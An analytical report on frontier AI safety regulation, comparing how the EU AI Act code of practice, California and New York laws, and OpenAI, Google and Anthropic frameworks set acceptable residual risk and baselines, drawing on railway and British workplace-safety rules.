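Developers must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

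The developer therefore chooses its own standard for acceptable risk. The code's glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria a developer uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable, which is circular and sets no minimum. But the developer has to defend its choice to a regulator, which no company policy requires. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. These are roughly the residual and unmitigated risks, so the AI Office can at least see how much the developer believes its safeguards reduce risk.

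The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version with the justification.

The demand for measurement applies to the tiers, and a tier need only describe capabilities. A developer could therefore meet it with a precise test of what its model can do and a purely verbal judgment that the remaining risk is "low". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, includes a tier that begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For biological weapons, it also proposes a test of the safeguards, which they pass if thousands of hours of red-teaming find no universal jailbreak (a single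 method that works on nearly any question). The code requires the first kind of measurement but not the second. METR notes that the code prescribes no particular way of judging the overall risk.

The code lightens some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access after release, for a new model that the developer may treat as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and there are no reasonable grounds to expect materially more risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code appeared and never went through the code's assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. For those duties, the test is close to requiring only that a new model be no riskier than existing ones.

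Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission accepts adherence to the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, but under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that hasn't signed still has to satisfy the Act by other means.

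### What the Commission can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to specific incidents.

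The AI Office took its first formal step in late August, when it sent developers requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received it. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October, and noted that the requests did not in themselves establish any breach.

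The Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether any developer's idea of acceptable risk is adequate. Its first such ruling could matter more than the wording of the code. If the Commission rejected a developer's justification because the remaining risk was too high, it would begin to set the acceptable level itself. Developers would still choose that level if the Commission objected only to missing documents or weak tests.

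### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model. The Act doesn't define what counts as adequate. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

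A law can require a developer to publish and follow a safety framework without requiring any particular level of safety. Suppose one company's framework limits the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack to 0.2%, and the company releases a model whose risk it estimates at 0.25%. It has broken its framework and can face a penalty. Another company promises only to keep risk at "acceptable levels" and releases a model with a risk of 0.5%. It has probably complied with its framework, although its model carries twice the risk. Enforcing these promises therefore gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

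The law still prevents a company from quietly ignoring a rule it has published, and it makes a framework with a clear commitment much more useful to outsiders than it was when the commitment was voluntary.

New York came close to requiring a level of safety. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. The bill did not say what probability of harm was unreasonable. A court would have had the final say, and could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer had fully followed its own policy.

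Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed that bar. The amendments, which the legislature passed in early 2026, replaced most of the original text with duties modelled on California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it. Some of its procedures are stricter than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, but it sets no limit on residual risk.

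The amendment is defensible because nobody knows how a court would decide what risk is unreasonable, and a developer might learn the answer only after a disaster or an expensive lawsuit. But the amendment also means that, under these two laws, neither state can now object to a release simply because it is dangerous if the developer has followed its own rules and reported honestly.

| Instrument | Requirement for residual risk | Who sets the level | What follows if risk exceeds it |
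|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Below thresholds set in advance | The company, with outside input | The company has promised not to deploy; no penalty |
| EU code of practice | "Acceptable", with a safety margin | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model; the Commission can enforce the underlying Act |
| California's SB 53 | None beyond the developer's framework | The developer | A penalty if the developer broke its framework |
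| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Ultimately the courts | Deployment would have been illegal |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | None beyond the developer's framework | The developer | A penalty if the developer broke its framework |

### OpenAI's attempt to comply

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It covers smaller harms than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

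OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier, for example, if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. If residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". It may deploy the model if the risk is acceptable after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for these three dangers, but the document gives no probabilities, either as estimates or as limits.

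It is debatable whether this meets the code's requirement for measurable criteria. In OpenAI's favour, the code requires tiers defined by capabilities and permits risk estimates in words rather than numbers, so leaving out a probability is not a breach. OpenAI also says that it decides before testing what performance levels would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. It doesn't publish those levels, but a public summary need not contain everything, and the AI Office is entitled to the full, unredacted framework.

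OpenAI's tiers use phrases such as "substantial capability uplift", which can't be measured without the unpublished figures. More importantly, the tiers don't determine the decision, because OpenAI doesn't specify which safeguards each tier requires or how much risk may remain once a model has reached it. The code requires a developer to justify how its use of the tiers *ensures* that risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's published text doesn't do this. The text's one example of a safety margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out. That allows for errors in measuring capability, but not for safeguards that work less well than expected, which the code also requires the margin to cover.

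The published document seems to fall short of the code in two places, even on a generous reading. First, it has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release addresses the problem better than testing beforehand. This may be sensible, but the code doesn't allow the substitution. The second gap is more recent and concerns the highest cyber tier, which repeats the Preparedness Framework's description of critical capability almost word for word. OpenAI determined in August that Astra might have reached that level. If it has, OpenAI needs a fourth tier, because the code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

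For cyberattacks and weapons, OpenAI can probably satisfy the code's wording if its unpublished performance levels are specific enough. But those levels would measure when a model becomes dangerous. An AI Office official who had all of them would still need OpenAI's confidential justification to learn how much danger the company considers acceptable, and the code would let OpenAI describe that amount in words rather than numbers.

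## Choosing the baseline for comparison

A rule that risk must return to its earlier level is ambiguous unless it specifies which earlier level. Older models have usually changed the risk by the time a company releases a new one, so the same release can look harmless against one baseline and dangerous against another.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company releases a model with its safeguards running and the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is then 0.22%.

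| Baseline | Yearly risk at the baseline | Risk after the release, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 0.10% | 2.2 |
| Today's world without generative AI | 0.12% | 1.8 |
| A year ago, just after the company released its previous model | 0.16% | 1.4 |
| All models available now | 0.20% | 1.1 |

Even with perfect safeguards, the company could not bring the risk back to its 2021 level, because other models and tools have already raised it to 0.20%. A single developer can meet a 2021 baseline only if the rule concerns how much its own model would help attackers who otherwise had only the tools of 2021.

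### Static and marginal baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes static historical baselines from marginal-risk baselines. To use a static baseline, a developer picks a date, such as 2023, and compares the risk from every later model with the risk at that date. With a marginal baseline, the developer compares each new model with what people can already do using available tools and models.

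A static baseline gives every model the same benchmark, so outsiders can tell whether a company has relaxed its standard. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a company with a static baseline could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to maintain that baseline without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline fixed at one date doesn't reflect those changes.

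A marginal baseline allows a company to respond to such changes. It also spares the company from paying for safeguards that attackers can avoid by switching to another model. But the Forum warns that this baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many releases each add too little risk to break a rule but together add a lot. It also warns that an irresponsible developer can move the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

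The Forum leaves the choice open, but suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to know what the current standards are. This would make it harder for one company to undercut the rest. It would still allow risk to rise, because safeguards of constant quality leave more residual risk as models become more capable. The Forum's members are also the companies that would bear the cost of a stricter baseline.

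### What each baseline makes easy or hard to justify

OpenAI's current framework uses a static baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It counts as High even if competing models offer the same help. This makes it easy to justify requiring safeguards, and hard to argue that a model doesn't need them because the information is available elsewhere.

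A 2021 baseline becomes harder to reconstruct every year. Researchers can forbid a control group to use AI, but they can't make its members forget what they have already learned from AI. Laboratory equipment may also have become cheaper since 2021. If a novice succeeds today with a model's help, cheaper equipment may be part of the reason.

OpenAI doesn't apply the 2021 baseline everywhere. Its High threshold for AI self-improvement compares the model's effect with the productivity of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. Its High threshold for cyberattacks refers to "existing bottlenecks" and gives no date. It is unclear whether OpenAI should still count a bottleneck as existing if a rival's model has already removed it.

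Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for all its misuse thresholds. The baseline changes as other technology improves, so risk that comes from cheaper laboratory equipment is not attributed to the model. Advances in generative AI do not change it, so, as with OpenAI's baseline, it is hard to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to other models. However, the comparison becomes more speculative as people come to rely on AI for defence. A world without generative AI would lack the AI tools that find and repair software flaws, so the baseline risk of a cyberattack might be higher than it was before such tools existed.

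The developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to measure against because the developer has both models and can run the same tests on each. A small update is easier to justify on this basis than a large jump in capability. But the comparison assumes the previous model's risk was acceptable. If the developer underestimated that risk, it will carry the error into every later decision that uses this baseline.

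None of the current policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic uses the previous model as the limit on residual risk. Google uses an earlier model to decide when to repeat its full assessment of dangerous capabilities. It repeats the assessment if a new version is materially more capable and the company believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, which may be several versions old, so a series of small improvements will eventually trigger a new assessment even if no single one would.

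If the baseline is everything now available, the first company to offer a dangerous capability has to account for all the risk it adds, while a company that follows with an equal model can argue that it adds almost none. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all used baselines of this kind when the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members in 2025. Microsoft's comparison explicitly included open-weights models, whose files anyone can download. Such a model raises the baseline more or less permanently, because its developer can't recall the copies.

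Policies can use the same term for different baselines. Meta and OpenAI both ask whether a model would make a "net new" harm possible, and OpenAI notes that Meta's policy partly inspired its criteria. Meta considers a harm net new if people couldn't already cause it with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. OpenAI considers it net new if people couldn't cause it with tools other than frontier AI, such as those available in 2021. Once one company has released a model that makes an attack possible, the attack is no longer net new under Meta's definition but still is under OpenAI's.

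### One baseline to require safeguards, another to judge them

OpenAI and Google use a baseline without today's AI to decide whether a model needs safeguards. To decide whether those safeguards are good enough, they allow a marginal comparison, in which OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models and Google considers those models' capabilities and safeguards. The strict baseline therefore guarantees that each company will examine its safeguards, but not that risk will return to the level of 2021 or of a world without generative AI.

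Anthropic's policy made a similar division in 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company measured risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised to remain more conservative than that developer and to press for regulation. It has since replaced that clause, but still uses a 2023 baseline in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. That threshold concerns models that could replace experts a team would need if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Because the baseline includes those models, it is somewhat more lenient than OpenAI's.

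### When a rival's conduct can change the requirement

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
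- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to confirm is hard to meet if the rival runs its model on its own servers, because outsiders can't see most of the safeguards. It is much easier for an open-weights model, which OpenAI could test directly. Public acknowledgement would prevent OpenAI from quietly lowering its standard.

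OpenAI includes the third condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it is weaker than it looks because it ties the minimum level of safeguards to the careless developer's. If that developer's safeguards stop almost nobody, OpenAI's could be more protective and still stop very few people. Several careful companies with the same clause could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The first condition limits how far they could go, but it compares the change with a world in which the careless developer's model is already available.

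When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it only allows OpenAI to weaken their safeguards, not remove them. OpenAI's separate rule against developing a Critical model further without adequate safeguards would also still be an obstacle to release.

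The clause does not help a company that reaches a capability first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If no rival had released a comparable model, OpenAI could not have cited a rival's conduct. OpenAI may also drop or change the clause when it rewrites the framework, as it plans to do.

Google gives itself more freedom. When it judges whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability threshold with less effective safeguards. Google reasons that releasing its own model is then less likely to increase risk materially. It doesn't promise to verify the facts to any particular standard, disclose that it relied on them or remain stricter than the other company. But the comparison is only one of several factors, alongside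 the strength of Google's safeguards, the scale of the release and the record of past misuse, and it doesn't automatically lower the requirement.

Google also allows itself to protect a model's weights less strictly if publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security. An earlier version of this rule, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, referred to comparable models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", but the current passage on security omits this qualification. Google argues that strict security has limited social value unless the whole field adopts it.

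Anthropic has rules that let it rely on rivals' conduct and others that oblige it to respond when rivals do better. The first set applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by arguing that its own contribution is small. In that case, its Risk Report must also cover:

1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
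2. how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
3. what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing them further;
4. what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Normally, the approval of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. This is the strongest procedural check in the three policies, because it takes the final decision away from the executives who run the company. But Anthropic doesn't define "a major role" or say who decides whether the argument has played one. The check also doesn't limit the risk, so the company can proceed at any level of risk if both bodies approve.

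Anthropic's commitments about competitors can also make its requirements stricter. If all competitors with "highly capable" models can strongly argue that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay development and release until it can. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

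The commitment to match competitors has a narrow scope. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crosses only a weapons threshold doesn't trigger it. The commitment also applies only if "all" competitors have a strong argument, so a single competitor without one releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic separately promises to delay if it is clearly ahead in reaching this level of capability. But it makes no firm promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not address this gap. In April 2026 the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover.

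### How small increases accumulate

Suppose that companies may release a model if it raises the current risk by no more than 20%, and that each of five successive releases raises it by the full 20%. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year, it grows as follows.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Multiple of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100% | 0.120% | 1.20 |
| Second | 0.120% | 0.144% | 1.44 |
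| Third | 0.144% | 0.173% | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 0.173% | 0.207% | 2.07 |
| Fifth | 0.207% | 0.249% | 2.49 |

After five releases, the risk is about 2.5 times higher (1.2⁵), although every release met its own test. The releases may come from five different companies, each of which can correctly say that it raised the risk it found by no more than a fifth. A static limit of 0.12% would have blocked every release after the first until someone improved the safeguards or reduced the risk in another way.

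The example assumes that every company uses its full allowance and that nothing else changes. Real releases may add much less risk. A new model may add almost none if it is no more useful to attackers than an existing model with equally weak safeguards. Risk accumulates when each release is a little more useful to attackers, or a little easier to misuse, than what they already have. Governments may also strengthen defences in the meantime. If better screening of DNA orders halved the risk, for instance, the final level would be about 1.25 times the original.

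A smaller allowance per release would help in theory. To keep the total increase from five releases within 20%, each could raise the risk by only about 3.7%. Nobody can estimate the probability of a mass-casualty attack that precisely, so companies couldn't reliably apply such a limit. A marginal test combined with a fixed ceiling on total risk would be more practical, because the ceiling would block further releases once it was reached, even if each increase looked small.

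Reporting both overall and marginal risk would at least make the increase visible. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess both, as GovAI points out. In the example, each report in a series would show the same 20% marginal increase, while the overall risk rose from 0.12% to 0.25%. Readers could see this only if the company gave numbers or used its verbal ratings consistently.

### When withholding one model achieves little

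Supporters of marginal baselines reply that one strict developer can't reduce the risk alone. If attackers can get equal help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives legitimate users of its benefits and barely hinders the attackers. This argument holds only under certain conditions.

The other model has to be equal in what attackers can get from it despite its safeguards. Suppose a rival's model is just as capable but lets only 10% of determined attackers through. If a second company releases an equally capable model with equally good safeguards, an attacker who fails with the first can try the second. If the outcomes are independent, the share who succeed with at least one model rises from 10% to 19%. The second release almost doubles the number of successful attackers, even though it is no worse than the first. The increase is smaller if the same jailbreaks work on both models, and disappears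 if the rival's model has no effective safeguards.

Attackers also need to get and keep access to the other model. A model that a rival offers only to vetted customers doesn't give most attackers an alternative. A model on a rival's servers is an alternative only until the rival withdraws it or improves its safeguards, whereas one with published weights remains available indefinitely. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If no equally capable model was available, the delay kept the new capabilities from attackers while it lasted.

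Comparing a model with its rivals also makes sense only if the danger comes from people who can choose between models. Someone who wants help with a weapon can switch from one to another. But if a model might cause harm on its own, a rival's equally dangerous model doesn't make it any safer, and releasing both creates two sources of danger. Google appears to recognise this difference, since it lists other companies' public models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse but leaves them out of the corresponding list for misalignment and automated AI research.

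Finally, the comparison holds only if withholding the model would not affect what other companies do. Suppose that three companies have equal models with weak safeguards, and each keeps its model on the market because the other two do. One company would achieve little by withdrawing alone, but if all three withdrew, attackers would lose access to all three models. A company's restraint can therefore matter more than its direct effect on attackers if it persuades rivals to show restraint too or gives a regulator a reason to require it.

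## Whether safeguards should bring risk back to its earlier level

After choosing a baseline, a company has to decide whether its safeguards must bring risk all the way back to that level. Anthropic recommends roughly a full return to baseline for the industry, and Meta's 2025 framework required something close to it. Most other developers allow some increase but don't say how much.

### What the threshold argument supports

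A company sets a capability threshold where it thinks a model without safeguards would begin to pose an unacceptable risk. The most direct argument for bringing risk back to its earlier level is that if the increase in risk is the reason for requiring safeguards, the safeguards should remove that increase before release.

This argument shows only that safeguards should return risk to its level just below the threshold, which may be above the baseline. In the earlier example based on Google DeepMind's policy, that level was 0.4% a year, against a baseline of 0.1%. The argument requires a return to the baseline only if models below the threshold add almost no risk. Google implies that they add almost none, since it deems such models acceptable because they should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm.

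The argument also assumes that the risk below the threshold was acceptable, and a company can't establish this just by setting the threshold there. In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for "significant risks" that might appear before a model reached the critical levels. In the weapons category, a model between the tracked and critical levels now needs an assessment of its residual risk, though it would have been just as dangerous before Google added the lower threshold.

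A company that returns risk to the baseline avoids making things worse, but the baseline itself may be too high. A yearly chance of 0.1%, for example, amounts to almost 5% over fifty years, and a government might reasonably want to reduce it.

### Consent and the price of a catastrophe

Another argument is that most of the people who would die in an attack don't use the model, and nobody asked them whether they would accept more danger. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets a stricter limit for risks imposed on the public than for risks to workers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit on a person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others expose them to a risk for the good of society as a whole.

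The public therefore gets ten times more protection but still bears some added risk. A right never to face extra risk without consent would rule out power stations and chemical plants as well as AI models. Lack of consent justifies a stricter limit, but it is not enough to show that risk must return to its earlier level.

The argument is more persuasive when it concerns who decides. HSE is a public body, and it set its limits after years of consulting the people affected. An AI developer has no comparable authority to decide how much more danger the public should accept. So returning risk to the baseline is a sensible default for a developer, at least until a government sets a different limit.

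Return to baseline also avoids putting a price on a catastrophe. To weigh risks against benefits in money, a company needs a value for each death it might help to cause. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of new roads. Suppose the attack in the invented example would kill 100,000 people. A release that raises its yearly probability from 0.10% to 0.19% would add 90 expected deaths a year, or £90 million at HSE's figure. The model would pass a cost-benefit test if it brought its users more than £90 million a year in benefits, which a popular model could easily do.

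Many people would reject that conclusion. HSE itself considers higher values appropriate for risks that people are especially averse to, and a value ten or a hundred times higher could reverse the conclusion. There is no agreed value for a deliberate epidemic, but people who disagree about it could still agree that a release should not make an epidemic more likely.

### Why a literal reading forbids every release

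Haugen and Kristiansen point out in *Risk Acceptance* that safeguards never remove all of the added risk and that each further reduction costs more. A company that took the return-to-baseline standard literally could therefore never release a model that would add any risk without safeguards. A ban may be right for some models, but a company that wants one should adopt it openly.

A workable standard therefore needs a tolerance. If residual risk may exceed the baseline by a share *t*, the safeguards must remove at least this share of the added risk:

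required *e* = 1 − *t* × baseline / (unmitigated − baseline)

In the invented example, the baseline risk is 0.1% a year and the unmitigated risk is 1.0%, so the model would add 0.9 percentage points. A tolerance of 10% above the baseline allows a residual risk of 0.11%. The safeguards may leave 0.01 percentage points of the added risk, so they must remove 98.9% of it.

| Residual risk allowed | Required *e* if unmitigated risk is 1.0% | Required *e* if unmitigated risk is 2.0% |
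|---|---|---|
| 5% above baseline (0.105%) | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 10% above baseline (0.110%) | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 50% above baseline (0.150%) | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Twice the baseline (0.200%) | 88.9% | 94.7% |

Safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk would have to let through a ninth as much to meet the 10% tolerance. The combination of measures in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would also miss the tolerance. The experts' forecasts implied that it would remove about 89% of the added risk, but it would have needed to remove about 97%.

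A percentage tolerance also becomes very strict when the baseline is very low. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.001% today and an unprotected model would raise it to 1.0%. A 10% tolerance would then require safeguards that remove 99.99% of the increase. If an attack is impossible today, 10% of zero is zero, and the standard again forbids every release. This matters for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers unprecedented routes to severe harm. For common harms, such as routine cyberattacks, the same 10% could allow thousands of additional attacks.

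A company can avoid this problem by setting the tolerance at a fixed amount, such as 0.01 percentage points a year, whatever the baseline. The return-to-baseline standard then becomes an acceptable-level standard that limits the increase in risk instead of the total.

### Benefits, defensive uses and early thresholds

A rule against any increase in risk can also prevent improvements that would save lives overall. HSE's example is electricity, which carries a yearly risk of death of around one in a million per person. A regulator who considered only that risk would have refused to allow electricity, even though it saves many more lives by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

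This objection is weaker when the benefit is defence against the same harm, because a return-to-baseline standard can count that benefit directly. Suppose the invented model leaves a residual risk of 0.19%, but also helps laboratories detect outbreaks and develop vaccines so quickly that the chance of a mass-casualty attack falls by half. The risk is then 0.095%, slightly below the baseline, and the model meets the standard without an exception. The company would need good evidence for the defensive effect, and would have to wait until defenders were using the model. Faster cancer research would not reduce the risk of an attack, so a company that wants to count it needs a standard that allows benefits to justify additional risk.

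Another objection is that companies often set thresholds early, to leave room for error. A model that has just crossed such a threshold may still pose an acceptable risk, in which case requiring a return to baseline would be excessive. For example, Anthropic decided in October 2024 that the capabilities specified in its first threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help did not call for its ASL-3 safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint for further testing.

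But a company can't also use its margin for error as room for more risk. Suppose it considers a risk of 0.4% acceptable and sets its threshold at 0.3% to allow for errors. If it then releases a model with an estimated residual risk of 0.38%, reasoning that the threshold was cautious, it has used up most of that margin. The model would exceed the 0.4% limit if its true risk were only a tenth higher than the estimate. When a threshold proves too strict, the company should change it publicly and explain why, as Anthropic did, rather than treat it as flexible when a release is due.

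### The railway rule: at least as safe as before

Older industries have developed several rules for this choice. The one that sounds most like a return to baseline is GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018), a short guide to such rules, explains it as being no more dangerous than what already exists for a similar function. The European railway standard EN 50126 covers it under the equivalent name GAME. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the international standard derived from EN 50126, lists it in an annex as one of three example acceptance criteria, so railways may choose another.

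French law makes the rule compulsory for trams and metros, and STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the French regulator's guide, explains how to apply it. A designer who wants to justify a new system by comparison with an existing one has to meet several conditions:

- the existing system has run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect;
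- it resembles the new system in its functions and operating conditions;
- the designer has identified every difference between the two;
- the designer has also checked the old system against current good practice, and has either corrected or justified any shortfall.

According to STRMTG, a designer can't justify a new system by showing that it is as safe as an existing one if the existing one is unsafe. If no comparable system exists, the designer can use an explicit risk analysis to show that the new system meets a safety objective set beforehand. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains that rules for automated road vehicles contain a similar provision. In both cases, a new technology with no suitable comparison needs its own standard.

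The railway rule also becomes stricter as good practice improves, while a marginal baseline for AI can become looser as rivals release riskier models.

Two good years would be much weaker evidence of safety for AI than for trams. Trams run every day, and minor accidents reveal defects before a major one occurs. Catastrophic attacks are so rare that two years would probably pass without one even if a model were dangerous. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack to 10%, there would still be an 81% chance of two years without one.

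The French regulator also restricts which benefits a designer may count. People who switch from cars to a new tram may be safer, but the designer can't use that gain to justify a less safe tram, because this would steadily lower the standard for trams. Nor can a designer offset a higher risk of derailment with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. The regulator does allow a weakness in one part of the system if another part or an operating rule makes up for it. By the same logic, an AI developer could rely on monitoring to compensate for unreliable refusals, but could not offset a higher risk of an epidemic with better cancer research. However, if the restriction makes a tram too expensive to build, people will continue to drive, which may be less safe.

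GAMAB still differs from return to baseline because it compares one system with another. A city that builds a second tram line as safe as the first will probably have more tram accidents in total. Similarly, a rule that each AI model must be no worse than existing ones allows total risk to rise. The railway standard's third criterion, minimum endogenous mortality, is closer to return to baseline because it requires a technical system to add no significant risk to what already exists.

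### The British rule: a ceiling and a duty to go lower

HSE divides risks into three regions. Outside exceptional cases, a risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk of death below one in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE is now reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

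The legal test of what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1949 mining case. Jack (2017) explains in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* that an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may omit a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the two and the risk is insignificant by comparison.

Suppose the developer of the invented model could improve its safeguards to remove 95% of the added risk instead of 90%. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the improvement would prevent 45 expected deaths a year, worth £45 million at HSE's 2001 value. The developer would have to make the improvement if it cost £45 million a year, and probably if it cost somewhat more. This would be true even if the model's risk were already below the upper limit.

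In practice, this duty matters more than HSE's upper limits on risk. HSE writes that these limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000. An AI policy that requires only an acceptable level of risk gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has reached that level.

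HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years (a 0.02% chance each year). The figure comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers judged the risk from the sites just tolerable after improvements.

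The invented model adds 0.09% a year, four and a half times this limit. With safeguards that removed 88.9% of the added risk, it would add 0.01%, or half the limit. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. Still, the comparison suggests that a 10% tolerance is not absurdly strict, especially since an attack that killed 100,000 people would presumably call for a much lower limit.

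Limits on individual risk give the opposite result. If 90 expected deaths a year are spread over eight billion people, each person's annual risk is about 1 in 90 million, far below the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. A developer could describe the model as extremely safe by reporting only individual risk, so policies on catastrophic harm need a limit on the probability of the event itself.

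### The medical device rule: benefits as a last resort

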